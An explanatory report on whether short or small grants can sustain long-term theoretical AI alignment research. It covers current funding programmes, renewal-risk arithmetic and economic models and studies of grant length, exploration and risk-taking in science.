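# Whether short, small grants can sustain long-term theoretical alignment research

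## What the research is, what the grants are, and what "sustain" means

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers in the field worry that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

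Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something and measure the difference. Within months they have legible output, meaning results that an outsider can judge quickly, such as a benchmark score, an experiment or a published paper.

Theoretical alignment research works on concepts and mathematics. It often starts from a common word that nobody can define precisely, such as "goal" or "agent". The researcher proposes a formal definition, tries to prove theorems with it, and then checks whether the theorems are informative about real systems. Often they aren't, and the researcher goes back to the definition. Proving a single theorem may take a week, but finding a definition worth proving theorems about can take years. A year that ends with a discarded definition may have been productive, but a funder will struggle to distinguish it from a wasted year.

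In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported work on risks from AI, paid Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research. Part of the plan was to formalise "goal-directedness" by defining mathematically what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who explained the decision in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), doubted that anyone would find a formalism that everybody accepts, but supported the work because such attempts expose hidden assumptions and should eventually lead to more precise terms. That is a reasonable case for the grant, but it provides no way to check after twelve months whether the money was well spent.

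### Three theory agendas

A theory agenda is a connected programme of conceptual or mathematical alignment research whose researchers expect to need several years to reach the main results. Three such agendas serve as examples throughout this report.

Agent foundations is research on the mathematics of goal-directed agents. It covers decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty (how strongly to believe a mathematical statement before anyone has proved it) and agents that are part of the world they model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set it out as a research agenda in 2014. MIRI ended its agent foundations programme in 2024, and smaller groups now continue the work. One of them, Dovetail Research, is among the 15 projects listed in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a funding line of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

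Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda dates from 2018. It builds on the mathematics of what a system can learn from a given amount of data and computation. Its aim is a theory of agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular design is aligned. Kosoy now pursues it at a research group called CORAL, with one of ARIA's active grants.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, published the basic paper on heuristic arguments in 2022. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity without proving it. One starts by assuming that the parts of a problem are independent, then revises the estimate when someone points out a connection. Mathematicians have long reasoned informally in this way about prime numbers. ARC wants rules for such arguments that are precise enough to apply to a neural network, so that researchers could explain the network's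 behaviour and notice when the same behaviour arises for a different reason. ARC was still publishing on the problem in 2025, and the general theory was unfinished.

In December 2026 these agendas are roughly twelve, eight and four years old. No grant programme described below advertises a term longer than three years, so anyone who has worked on one of the older two from the start has needed either an employer or a series of grants.

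### Short is not the same as small

A short grant lasts about a year or less, after which the researcher must apply again. A small grant pays for roughly one person's salary and costs, whatever its length. Many alignment grants have been both short and small, so the two properties are easy to confuse.

A grant's size and length can vary separately, as the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 awards show. Shimi's grant was short and small. In the same batch, EA Funds reported $250,000 for Amon Elders to do a doctorate in computer science. That is more than four times as much as Shimi's grant, but it still supports one person, so it is small and long. A grant can also be large and short. UK AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, offers up to £1 million per project, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends a length of four to six months where the institute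 pays directly. A grant near that ceiling could hire a team for half a year.

To judge a grant's size, one has to divide the total by its length. A grant of $300,000 over two years provides $150,000 a year, about enough for one researcher and their expenses. Over one year, the same sum might pay two people. Short grants and small grants also need different remedies, since a funder can lengthen a grant without adding people to it, or add people for only one year.

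Renewal risk is the chance that funding stops at the end of a grant although the research is unfinished, and it grows with each renewal needed. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of success at each renewal, independent of the others. A six-year agenda on one-year grants needs five renewals, and the chance of getting all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. On three-year grants it needs one, and the chance is 80%. The true gap is likely to be narrower because real renewals are not independent, since a funder who has said yes twice probably thinks well of the researcher. One anonymous doctoral student in the 2021 batch did get renewed funding, receiving $41,869 for the third and fourth years of a PhD after a first grant in August 2019.

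Finally, a grant can pay for a project or for a person. John Wentworth's $35,000 grant in 2021 was nominally for a project, testing the "natural abstraction hypothesis", which is roughly the idea that different minds learning about the same world arrive at the same high-level concepts. But EA Funds said it made the award mostly because of Wentworth's earlier work and the prospect of more like it. David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge got up to $200,000 for students and computing, with no restriction on its use. This is close to general support, which is money for a person or organisation that is not tied to one project. Gleave accepted that the grant might pay for a student the fund would not have chosen, but thought the freedom to make quick offers justified that risk.

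The Alignment Project is at the other extreme. Its funding agreement is with the host institution, and UK AISI terminates it if the researcher moves to another university during the project.

### What current programmes offer

The Alignment Project is the largest of the recent programmes. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the round awarded over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

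Two other calls closed in the second half of 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, funds foundational research on the risks that arise when many AI agents act for different owners. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants with office space and computing in San Francisco and Berlin. Its latest call covered locally owned computing, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. An agenda like Kosoy's would not fit either call well.

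ARIA's "opportunity seeds", the grants that support Kosoy and Dovetail, suit theory much better. ARIA's *Opportunity seed funding call Mathematics for Safe AI* allowed grants of up to two years. The agency has since moved the area into a rolling call, *Rolling opportunity seeds*, which allows up to three years.

EA Funds, a charitable programme, closed the Long-Term Future Fund and opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The old fund had for years been the obvious place for an independent researcher to apply. Lowe Lundin, who heads the new fund, writes in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that the old one had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore roughly $42,000. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the new fund's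 terms.

| Programme | Sum per grant | Length | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK AISI) | £50,000 to £1 million | 4–6 months recommended if UK AISI pays directly; 6–24 months in general | Closed; similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety (Cooperative AI Foundation) | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1–2 years | Closed 8 August |
| AI nodes (Foresight Institute) | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 | Short or multi-year | Closed 31 October |
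| Opportunity seeds (ARIA) | £10,000 to £500,000 | No minimum; up to 3 years | Rolling |
| Transformative AI Fund (EA Funds) | Usually $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | None published | Always open |
| Long-Term Future Fund (EA Funds) | About $42,000 on average | Varied | Closed August 2026 |

By these definitions, not all of today's grants are short, and not all are small. A theorist who wins a three-year seed grant from ARIA has time to discard a definition and start again. The weakness is that funding may stop when the grant ends. UK AISI may give a project more money but does not guarantee it, and sometimes the programme itself ends. When UK AISI announced the first 60 awards, it expected to open a second round in the summer. According to the programme's page, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although UK AISI expects to run other academic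 grants. A researcher who had planned to reapply would lose that option through no fault of their own.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund raises the same problem in a milder form. The fund's former head, Caleb Parikh, gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), including better uses for the managers' time, legal friction over unusual grants (such as grants to individuals) and the arrival of other funders. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining balance and gave about $0.9 million to the new fund. Where they had permission, they also forwarded applications to a new platform on which several donors share evaluators and split costs. The platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he expected about $20 million of grants in the first round and hoped for further rounds every three months.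 The total available to individuals may well have gone up, but the fund's past grantees now have to persuade new people, or the same people under new rules.

The successor fund describes its money as "tolerant of failure". Lundin means that most grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. A fund can hold that view and still drop every grantee after one disappointing year. The tolerance that matters for a theory agenda is a funder's commitment to keep paying even if the first period brings no result. The new fund also emphasizes getting projects started. Its remit includes technical research in general, so it does not exclude a theorist in the sixth year of an agenda, but it was not set up to find such applicants.

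Staged funding means paying for a project in steps and deciding after each whether to continue. Foresight Institute may fund larger multi-year projects this way, releasing each instalment once the grantee has met and reported on the previous milestones. It prioritises work with concrete deliverables within one to three years. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, so someone else must cover the costs until each payment arrives. For a researcher with no employer, that would be a university or nonprofit that agrees to act as host.

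Both arrangements are open to theory. UK AISI states no preference between theoretical and empirical work, or between immediate and long-term effects, and it accepts a research paper as a deliverable. The first 60 projects include mathematics, learning theory and a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on the design of incentives and information for AI systems. But applicants must meet all five selection criteria in UK AISI's *How to apply*, one of which calls for "clear, tangible outputs" that contribute to applications, policy or safer AI. A researcher who already has a framework to extend can honestly promise such outputs, but one still looking for the right definition can promise a paper and hardly that it will be useful to anyone yet.

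### Three tests of "sustain"

Retention, accumulation and succession are three tests of whether a grant system sustains a line of research. A weaker test, whether anyone is still working on it, is too easy to pass.

Retention is whether the researcher can stay in the work. The evidence is whether people who began on an agenda are still working on it several years later and, if not, why they left. A departure counts against the funding if the money ran out, but not if the idea turned out to be wrong. These reasons can be hard to separate, because a researcher with four months of salary left has a reason to find the idea less promising.

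The test of accumulation is whether later papers use the definitions and theorems of earlier ones. A researcher could live on one-year grants for a decade and still fail this test if every application needed a new project with its own tidy result. There are records of what happened to researchers who did live on such grants, and their output varied a great deal.

Succession means that new people replace those who leave. It depends on a grant's size at least as much as on its length. A grant that covers one salary cannot also fund a student, however long it lasts, whereas Krueger's laboratory grant was largely for students. Length matters for training. UK AISI will pay a doctoral student for work on a funded project, but does not intend its grants to cover a full four-year PhD. Organisations with several researchers, such as the nonprofit Resolution, have an advantage in succession over any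 project funded by a single-salary grant.

None of the tests measures whether an agenda is correct. Researchers could stay with an agenda, build steadily on its results, and attract students even if it was mistaken from the start. In that case, it would have been better for everyone if the funder had stopped paying early.

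## What economic models say about short and long funding

Most economic models relevant to grant length describe company managers, start-ups or university laboratories, and none describes alignment theory. But each isolates one effect of a funding rule, and several of those effects would also apply to a theorist on a grant.

### Renewal risk

The table below adds two-year grants to the earlier example of a six-year agenda with an 80% chance of renewal each time. It also shows the average number of years funded.

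| Grant length | Renewals needed | Chance of six funded years | Average years funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 33% | 3.7 |
| 2 years | 2 | 64% | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 1 | 80% | 5.4 |

Short grants look less bad on the averages than on the chances of finishing, but the averages understate their disadvantage. If the main results come at the end, a theorist who stops in the fourth year may leave only half-tested definitions that nobody else can use.

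The table assumes that the odds are the same at every renewal, that the decisions are independent, and that there is only one funder. Equal odds are doubtful, because a funder deciding on three more years has more at stake and may be stricter. But it would have to be much stricter to cancel the benefit. Even if the single three-year renewal were as hard to get as three one-year renewals in a row, the agenda would have a 51% chance, well above 33%.

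The gap narrows somewhat if renewals are not independent. Suppose half of the researchers have a 95% chance at each renewal and half have a 65% chance. The average at the first renewal is still 80%, but about 44% of those on one-year grants remain funded through the end of the sixth year.

A second funder helps more. If a researcher whose renewal fails has a 50% chance of funding elsewhere, the chance of surviving each renewal rises to 90% and the chance of six funded years to 59%. If the second funder is as generous as the first, the chance of six funded years is 82%. These gains shrink if the funders rely on the same opinions, which is a drawback of the new platform where several donors share evaluators. The months without salary between a refusal and the next offer are also not counted in these figures.

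When a fund closes, all its grantees lose their renewals at once. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) compares the period a grant contract covers with the period over which the recipient's investment produces returns. For a theorist, the investment might be two years spent mastering an unusual branch of mathematics. If the contract covers the whole period of returns and the foundation can pay, it doesn't matter to the theorist whether the foundation exists afterwards. If the contract is shorter, the theorist needs the foundation to survive and then to choose the renewal over everything else it could fund.

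Grant size affects whether researchers lose their funding separately or together. Three theorists who work on one agenda with separate one-year grants have about a 3.5% chance of all lasting six years, but a 70% chance that at least one does. A single grant for the group, renewed each year at the same odds, has a 33% chance of keeping all three for six years, and otherwise all three lose their funding. Separate small grants therefore give an agenda a fairly good chance of surviving, though they are very unlikely to keep the whole team together.

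### The cost of competing

Researchers have to apply for each renewal, which takes time away from research. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024), an overview of grant economics, cites a survey in which astronomers reported spending an average of 116 hours on each application. At that rate, applying for six one-year grants would take about 17 working weeks, and applying for two three-year grants would take about six, even if every application succeeded. An application to a small charitable fund probably takes less time.

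Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modelled what determines this effort. In their model, the funder wants the most valuable ideas but can only rank proposals. A strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea than a poor one, so writing effort helps to separate them. When the funder supports a smaller share of applicants, those with good ideas must put in more effort to stand out or accept a lower chance of funding. In the extreme case, with a perfect panel and one award among very many applicants, the science that researchers give up to write proposals is worth as much as the science that the award supports. The loss is smaller with imperfect panels, because extra polish is less likely to improve an applicant's chances when reviewers struggle to judge which proposals are better. The Alignment Project's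 first round funded only about 7% of applications, so this loss of research is a realistic worry.

The effort wasted on applications grows when applicants want the grant for reasons other than the research, such as the promotion and prestige that Gross and Bergstrom considered. These motives make everyone put more work into proposals without changing who wins, and when awards are few the programme can be a net loss for science. For an independent theorist the grant is also the salary, which is a stronger motive than prestige. Shorter forms may not help. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application, researchers spent more time on it.

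One remedy is a partial lottery, in which the panel rejects weak proposals and picks winners at random from the rest. In the model, a lottery that admits 45% of applicants is as efficient as a contest that funds 45%, no matter how few of them it funds, though the average funded project is somewhat weaker. Another remedy is to fund people for completed work, so that the effort they spend competing produces research. That would suit a theorist with a track record but not a newcomer, who has no completed work to submit.

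Longer grants have a mixed effect on this waste, because winners apply less often but each round is more competitive. If there is enough money to fund 30 of 100 theorists at a time, then with one-year grants all 100 apply each year and 30% succeed. With three-year grants, 20 are in the middle of a grant, so the other 80 apply for ten places and 12.5% succeed. Gross and Bergstrom modelled a single competition with illustrative numbers and left open whether many small grants do more for science than a few large ones.

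### What a renewal test does to the choice of problem

Unlike the analysis so far, *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) covers the case where the researcher's plans depend on the funding rule. In its model, an employer hires someone for two periods. In each period the employee can use a known method, try a new one or do nothing, and the employer sees only whether the result was a success or a failure.

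A theorist might face the same choice over two years. Extending an established framework gives a result with probability 0.5 each year. A new definition has a 4/9 probability of being sound. If sound, it gives a result with probability 0.9 each year, and otherwise it never does. The new definition therefore has a 4/9 × 0.9 = 0.4 probability of giving a result in the first year, lower than the established framework's 0.5.

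The new definition is still the better choice, because the theorist learns from trying it. After a success, the theorist knows that the definition is sound and continues with it. After a failure, the theorist goes back to the old framework. The expected number of results is

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.06,

against 1.00 for two years with the old framework. By Manso's general condition, the attempt would be worthwhile even if the first-year chance were as low as about 0.36, provided that a success still raised the later chance to 0.9. A longer horizon makes the case stronger, since the theorist can use what the first year taught for more years. Over six years, the same plan yields 3.7 expected results against 3.0.

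If the funder renews only theorists who have a result after one year, the old framework gives a 50% chance of renewal and the new definition 40%. A theorist who needs the salary will choose the old framework.

The rule also makes the new definition less valuable to those who try it anyway, because they have no second year in which to go back to the old framework if it fails. Expected results are then 0.76 with the new definition and 0.75 with the old framework, so the new definition's advantage shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. A theorist who cared only about results would still choose the new definition, so most of the harm in this example comes from people protecting their income.

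Manso found the cheapest pay scheme that persuades the employee to explore. It pays nothing extra for early success, since that would favour the known method, but it does pay for success in both periods and for success after a failure. If the new method is risky enough, the scheme also pays for early failure, because failure is then the best evidence that the employee tried something new. The theorist's definition is not that risky. It makes a first-year failure 1.2 times as likely as the old framework does, but two results in a row 1.44 times as likely, so the funder does better to reward two results in a row than early failure.

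A series of short contracts cannot reproduce this scheme. If the first contract pays for success, the employee uses the known method, and if it pays for failure, the employee does nothing. Short contracts therefore make exploration more expensive for the employer, or impossible if the new method takes enough extra work. They add no cost for routine work, which may be why they seem harmless to funders who mostly support projects with predictable results.

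People who dislike routine or enjoy new methods are an exception, and many theorists presumably chose the field for that reason. The model probably overstates how much anyone would have to pay them to explore. But their enjoyment does not raise the 40% chance that a grant for work on a new definition will be renewed.

Job security is not always good in Manso's model. The threat of dismissal helps when people are mainly tempted to do nothing, but it can do harm when they are mainly tempted to retreat to safe problems. Manso also found that exploration needs prompt feedback, because people have to know when to abandon the new method. A three-year grant with frank comments each year would fit the model better than one with no feedback for three years. Manso gives tenure as one example of a commitment that frees researchers to explore. Laboratory experiments have since given the theory some support.

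The example favors funders who decide quickly because its agenda is easier to test than most theory agendas. One bad year cuts the probability that the definition is sound from 44% to 7%.

### Why visible results reward caution

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains why it is hard for a funder to demand only evidence of work, rather than success. The scientific community sees what researchers publish, but not how hard they worked or how bold a failed attempt was, so it can't tell whether a project without results was daring or the researcher was lazy. To motivate effort, it has to give greater rewards to researchers who publish than to those who don't, which penalises risky projects because they fail more often.

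Very large rewards for major discoveries could restore the balance, but they would make a scientific career very risky. In the model, scientists set their own reward system and prefer a flatter one. In the numerical example, a project's chance of publication is effort × (1 − risk), and the average value of a publication equals the project's risk. Full effort at a risk of 0.5 yields the most science, 0.25 per person. Under the reward system that scientists prefer, they produce about 0.203, roughly a fifth less. Gross and Bergstrom proved that scientists are cautious under their preferred system when effort affects only the chance of publication. For the more realistic case, in which effort also improves the work, they give only a numerical example.

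Gross and Bergstrom apply their argument to grant renewals. Funders often run special programmes for risky research and then ask applicants what their previous grants produced. Gross and Bergstrom think asking about past results may be a reasonable compromise for funders who can check only outputs, but it still discourages risk. A theorist on one-year grants has to answer that question every year, and complaints about having to produce legible output are common among alignment researchers too.

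The same model suggests that a funder who stays close to the work could avoid this problem. If the community could observe effort, it could pay everyone who worked hard the same amount, and researchers would choose the most productive level of risk even if nobody could observe the risk. A grantmaker who reads a theorist's notes and discusses the dead ends has much of this information about effort, unlike a panel that compares hundreds of strangers. The model covers one project per scientist and treats all scientists as alike, so it doesn't account for theorists who keep a safe side project to have something to show in the annual report.

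A research community can also become more cautious without anyone changing their behaviour. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a community in which the kinds of laboratory that win more credit become more common. Unless successful risky work earns much more credit than safe work, selection tends to favour cautious laboratories. This threatens the continuity of theory agendas, because the people left to train newcomers are those whose style of work survived earlier funding rounds.

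### The case for being able to stop

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, accept that tolerating failure encourages people to attempt new things, but they object that it also changes what the funder is willing to support. This objection applies to the long, patient grants that the earlier arguments seem to favour.

In their model, a venture needs money in two stages, and the first stage reveals something about its prospects. After a bad first stage, further investment would lose money on average, so an investor who can stop pays for the second stage only after a good first stage. An investor who has promised to continue pays in either case, and has to recover the expected loss by taking a larger share of the successes. Entrepreneurs who fear failure will accept a smaller share in return for that promise. For some ventures, however, no share is large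 enough to cover the loss, and only an investor who can stop will fund them.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf illustrate this with two doctoral programmes in economics. Chicago had a reputation for cutting much of each class after the general exams, whereas MIT graduated most of the students it admitted. Their model implies that Chicago could take a chance on unconventional applicants, while MIT had to be more careful. Similarly, a fund that promises everyone six years of support will look for people with strong records, and may turn away an unknown applicant with a strange idea, even if it would have funded that person for one year.

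If enough entrepreneurs dread failure, every investor may offer to tolerate it in order to attract them, and then nobody finances the most experimental ventures. But universities and government laboratories have often both tolerated failure and supported radical work, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf attribute to their not needing a profit. Alignment charities don't need a profit either, but their budgets are fixed, so each year they fund an unproductive agenda leaves less money for other applicants.

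A funder who chooses once and for all also has to choose on little evidence. In a model that Carnehl and colleagues summarise, noisier evaluation attracts more weak applicants, because merit then has less influence on who wins. This probably applies to theory, since definitions are harder to judge than experiments. Their overview stresses staged grants as a way to encourage researchers to use the money productively. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) similarly argue that the potential of an early-stage venture in a new technology is virtually impossible to know without investing in it step by step.

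Promising long-term funding can also weaken effort. In the model in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), success ends the researcher's funding, so generous future funding gives the researcher a reason to use current money badly. The funder responds by making future funding less attractive. This model fits a project with a definite end better than it fits alignment theory, where a good result usually makes the next grant easier to get.

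Jaag proves a more general result in favour of flexibility. If one decision-maker with the right aims chooses both the early investment and whether to continue, and nobody else reacts to the rule, the freedom to stop can never do worse than a promise to continue, because the decision-maker can always choose to continue anyway. A promise gains value when somebody else must put in early effort that no contract can specify, and will put in less if the work may stop. Jaag's model concerns a foundation's own staff and partners, and he warns against reading it as a model of grants, but a theorist deciding whether to spend two years on unfamiliar mathematics faces a similar calculation.

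Staging works only if money is available for the later stages. In separate work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf find that investors who expect future funding to be scarce shift towards less innovative ventures. Giving a venture more money at the start protects it from a later shortage, but the investor loses part of the value of being able to stop funding it. A one-year grant is therefore a good first stage for a long research agenda only if some funder will have money for the second.

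### How much one year reveals

The case for staging is easiest to see with a fixed budget. For example, a fund can pay for 12 researcher-years, and one candidate in four is productive, but the fund cannot tell which in advance. If it commits to two people for six years each, it expects 12 × 1/4 = 3 productive years.

Alternatively, the fund can try six people for a year each, which yields 1.5 productive years on average. The chance that at least one of the six is productive is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. If one year reveals who is productive, the fund can spend the other six years on those people, which adds an average of 6 × 0.82 = 4.9 productive years. The total is about 6.4, more than twice as many for the same money. All of these grants are small, so the gain comes entirely from being able to stop funding people who turn out to be unproductive.

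However, the fund should concentrate the remaining money on one person. If two of the six prove productive and share it equally, each gets four years in total and neither completes a six-year agenda. Giving it all to one person results in an 82% chance that a productive theorist gets at least six years, compared with 44% if the fund commits to two people at the start.

The result depends on what the fund can see after the first year. In the table below, a "sign" is any early result that persuades the fund to continue. If nobody shows one, the fund picks somebody at random.

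| How the fund spends 12 researcher-years | Expected productive years |
|---|---|
| Two people for six years, no decision to stop | 3.0 |
| Six people for one year, which reveals everything | 6.4 |
| Six people for one year; 60% of productive and 20% of unproductive theorists show a sign | 4.2 |
| Six people for one year, which reveals nothing | 3.0 |
| Six people for one year; 20% of productive and 40% of unproductive theorists show a sign | 2.4 |
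| Two people for three years, which reveal everything | 4.1 |

The fifth row, where staging does worse than commitment, is plausible. The theorists who matter most might spend their first year discarding definitions while others publish tidy extensions of known results. A fund that rewards those papers would then systematically drop the more important theorists.

Staging could also lower the share of productive candidates if, as in Manso's model, the prospect of a review pushes people towards safe problems. If one year fully reveals who is productive, that share would have to fall from one in four to about one in twelve before committing to two people did as well as staging. If a year reveals little, even a slight shift towards safe problems makes staging the worse choice.

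Which side of the economic dispute is right therefore depends on how much a funder can learn about a theorist in one year. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf distinguish risky ventures from experimental ones, whose first stage is informative. A risky research agenda can look much the same after twelve months whether or not it will succeed, in which case the right to stop funding it then is worth almost nothing. Someone trying to prove a bound in learning theory has probably shown a competent reader a good deal after a year, while someone looking for the right definition of an agent may have shown very little. If three years are enough to tell, a fund can offer three-year grants, review them seriously at the end, and keep much of the benefit of funding in stages.

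## What studies of grants in other sciences found

Manso's model predicts that people avoid untried ideas when next year's money depends on this year's results. Economists have tested this in a laboratory, asked thousands of professors about hypothetical grants, and compared scientists with different kinds of real funding. Other studies of late grants measure how many people leave because of a gap in funding. Much of the evidence comes from biomedicine, and none of it covers alignment researchers separately.

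### A laboratory test of early renewal

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had 379 volunteers run an imaginary lemonade stand on a computer. In each of 20 periods, the player chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw the profit and a hint from customers. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and warned that other places might need a very different one. The best location was the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade instead of the manager's expensive, sour, green kind. A player who moved there had to change several things at once before earning as much as with the old recipe.

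Players differed only in how they were paid. The experimenters counted pay in "francs" worth one US cent each. The table shows how often players in each group ended at the school and how often, in the first ten periods, they tried a location other than the business district.

| Pay scheme | Ended at the best location | Early choices outside the business district |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs per period | 60% | 60% |
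| Half of all profits | 40% | 51% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods only | 80% | 82% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are below 800 francs | 45% | 47% |
| The same, with 250 francs in severance pay if the game ends early | 65% | 59% |

Players whose early profits did not count toward their pay explored the most and did best. Their stands also earned more per period over the whole game (111 francs, against 96 for players who got half of all profits), so their early experiments more than paid for themselves. Players on a fixed wage came in between. Exploring cost them nothing, but they had no reason to do it well, and only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, against 82% of those paid from later profits.

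The fourth scheme most resembles a one-year grant with a renewal test. Ederer and Manso set the threshold low enough that a player could pass by following the old recipe. Under threat of dismissal, most players stayed in the business district. Severance pay partly offset this effect. A grantmaker could copy it by promising several months' salary if it refuses renewal, which costs far less than guaranteeing a second term.

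The evidence for severance pay is weaker than the table suggests. The location figures for the last two schemes leave out players whose game ended early, which happened to more players under the scheme with severance pay (27%) than under the one without it (18%). When Ederer and Manso compared everyone's location after the first ten periods, they could not distinguish the benefit of severance pay from chance, although players who had it did explore more.

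Players might also have read their contract as a clue about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both the profit-share contract and the one that ignored early profits, then rolled a die to determine which applied. Of those who got the contract that ignored early profits, 69% still ended at the school.

Exploring is easier in the lemonade stand game than in theoretical research. In the game, a better location exists, the player can try it twenty times in an hour, and the profit appears after every attempt. A theorist with a new definition has none of these advantages. The stakes were also low, at about $24 per person, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a year's income depends on the outcome.

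*Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026 the registry still listed the trial as ongoing, with no results.

### What professors would do with a longer grant

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey of 4,175 professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities, in fields from medicine to history. Each professor imagined receiving a grant with a randomly assigned size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, projects further from current work, larger ongoing projects, and greater accuracy.

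Overall, 53% chose riskier projects, and the length of the grant made almost no difference. But longer grants did encourage tenured professors to take risks. The effect of tripling a grant's length on risk-taking would be about 11 percentage points greater for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that tenured professors have the security, reputation and resources to take risks, whereas the university judges untenured ones on a timetable that an extra year of grant money does not change.

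Tripling the length of a grant cut the share of people who chose faster work by about six percentage points, from an average of 36%.

Myers and Tham call all these effects small because changing a grant's length or amount by a realistic 15–30% shifts the choice of strategy by only one or two points. This is a fair conclusion about adjustments to existing government grants. But a charity that moved from one-year to three-year grants would be making a much larger change, and the survey can't show the effect because none of its hypothetical grants was shorter than two years.

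The survey varied the amount and length of grants independently, so a longer grant meant the same money spread over more years, and some professors had to imagine $100,000 lasting a decade. But a theorist who lives on a grant needs the same amount each year, so the total has to grow with the length. Adding the average effects of length and amount gives a rough estimate for that case. Tripling both would lower the share of professors choosing speed by about nine percentage points, but raise the share choosing riskier projects by only about three.

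With larger grants, professors leaned towards expanding their existing work, and with smaller ones towards new directions. Companies tend to do the reverse when they receive a windfall. One explanation Myers and Tham offer is that a new project needs scarce people, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a professor with a lot of money finds it easier to spend it on existing work. But the effect was small. Doubling the grant reduced the share of professors choosing new directions by about one percentage point, and this result was no longer statistically significant once Myers and Tham corrected for the number of effects they had tested.

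#### Money against time

In a second exercise, a donor offers the professor either a short grant of a stated amount or a longer one, and the professor names the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. On average, professors were willing to exchange $782,000 over three and a half years for $607,000 over eight years.

Myers and Tham summarise the answers with a formula for the value of a grant of amount *A* and length *D*:

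value = *A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ)

If γ were 1, the length of the grant would not matter, and if it were 0.5, the same percentage increase in money or time would be worth the same. The estimate was 0.77, and leaving out the most extreme answers raised it slightly. At 0.77, a 1% increase in money is worth three to four times as much as a 1% increase in time. By the same formula, a professor would give up about 19% of the total to have twice as long to spend it.

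Researchers who depend on grants for their pay may want long grants more than these professors did. The professors had an average salary of about $157,000, of which only about $25,000 came from grants. For them, the end of a grant is mainly a deadline for spending research money, but for an independent theorist it is also the end of their pay. Under the average trade above, the yearly budget falls from about $223,000 to $76,000, which is tolerable only if somebody else covers most of the professor's salary.

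The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has offered this trade in practice since 2015. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award lasts about 30% longer than the usual grant and pays 10–20% less in total. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to dismiss staff.

These findings all come from answers about hypothetical grants, and only 3.3% of the professors who were emailed completed the survey. Myers and Tham randomly varied the reminders and rewards to correct for non-response, and the correction barely changed the results. They conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how the winners work.

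### Scientists on Howard Hughes money

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines what scientists did with real long-term funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, appoints biomedical scientists for renewable terms and lets them choose their own problems. Terms were five years at the time and are now seven. The first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment had time to wind down their work. The usual alternative was an NIH grant for a particular project, and the NIH panel expected results from that project.

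Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed as Hughes investigators in the mid-1990s with just under 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used prizewinners because Hughes investigators are already outstanding when appointed, so a comparison with the average NIH grantee would prove little. They estimated each scientist's probability of a Hughes appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to prizewinners whose records made an appointment likely. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the year of appointment. This removes the effect of any lasting difference in ability between the groups, as long as their output would otherwise have changed in the same way.

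Judging by the comparison, the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they would have without Hughes funding, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, and they were more likely to move into new topics.

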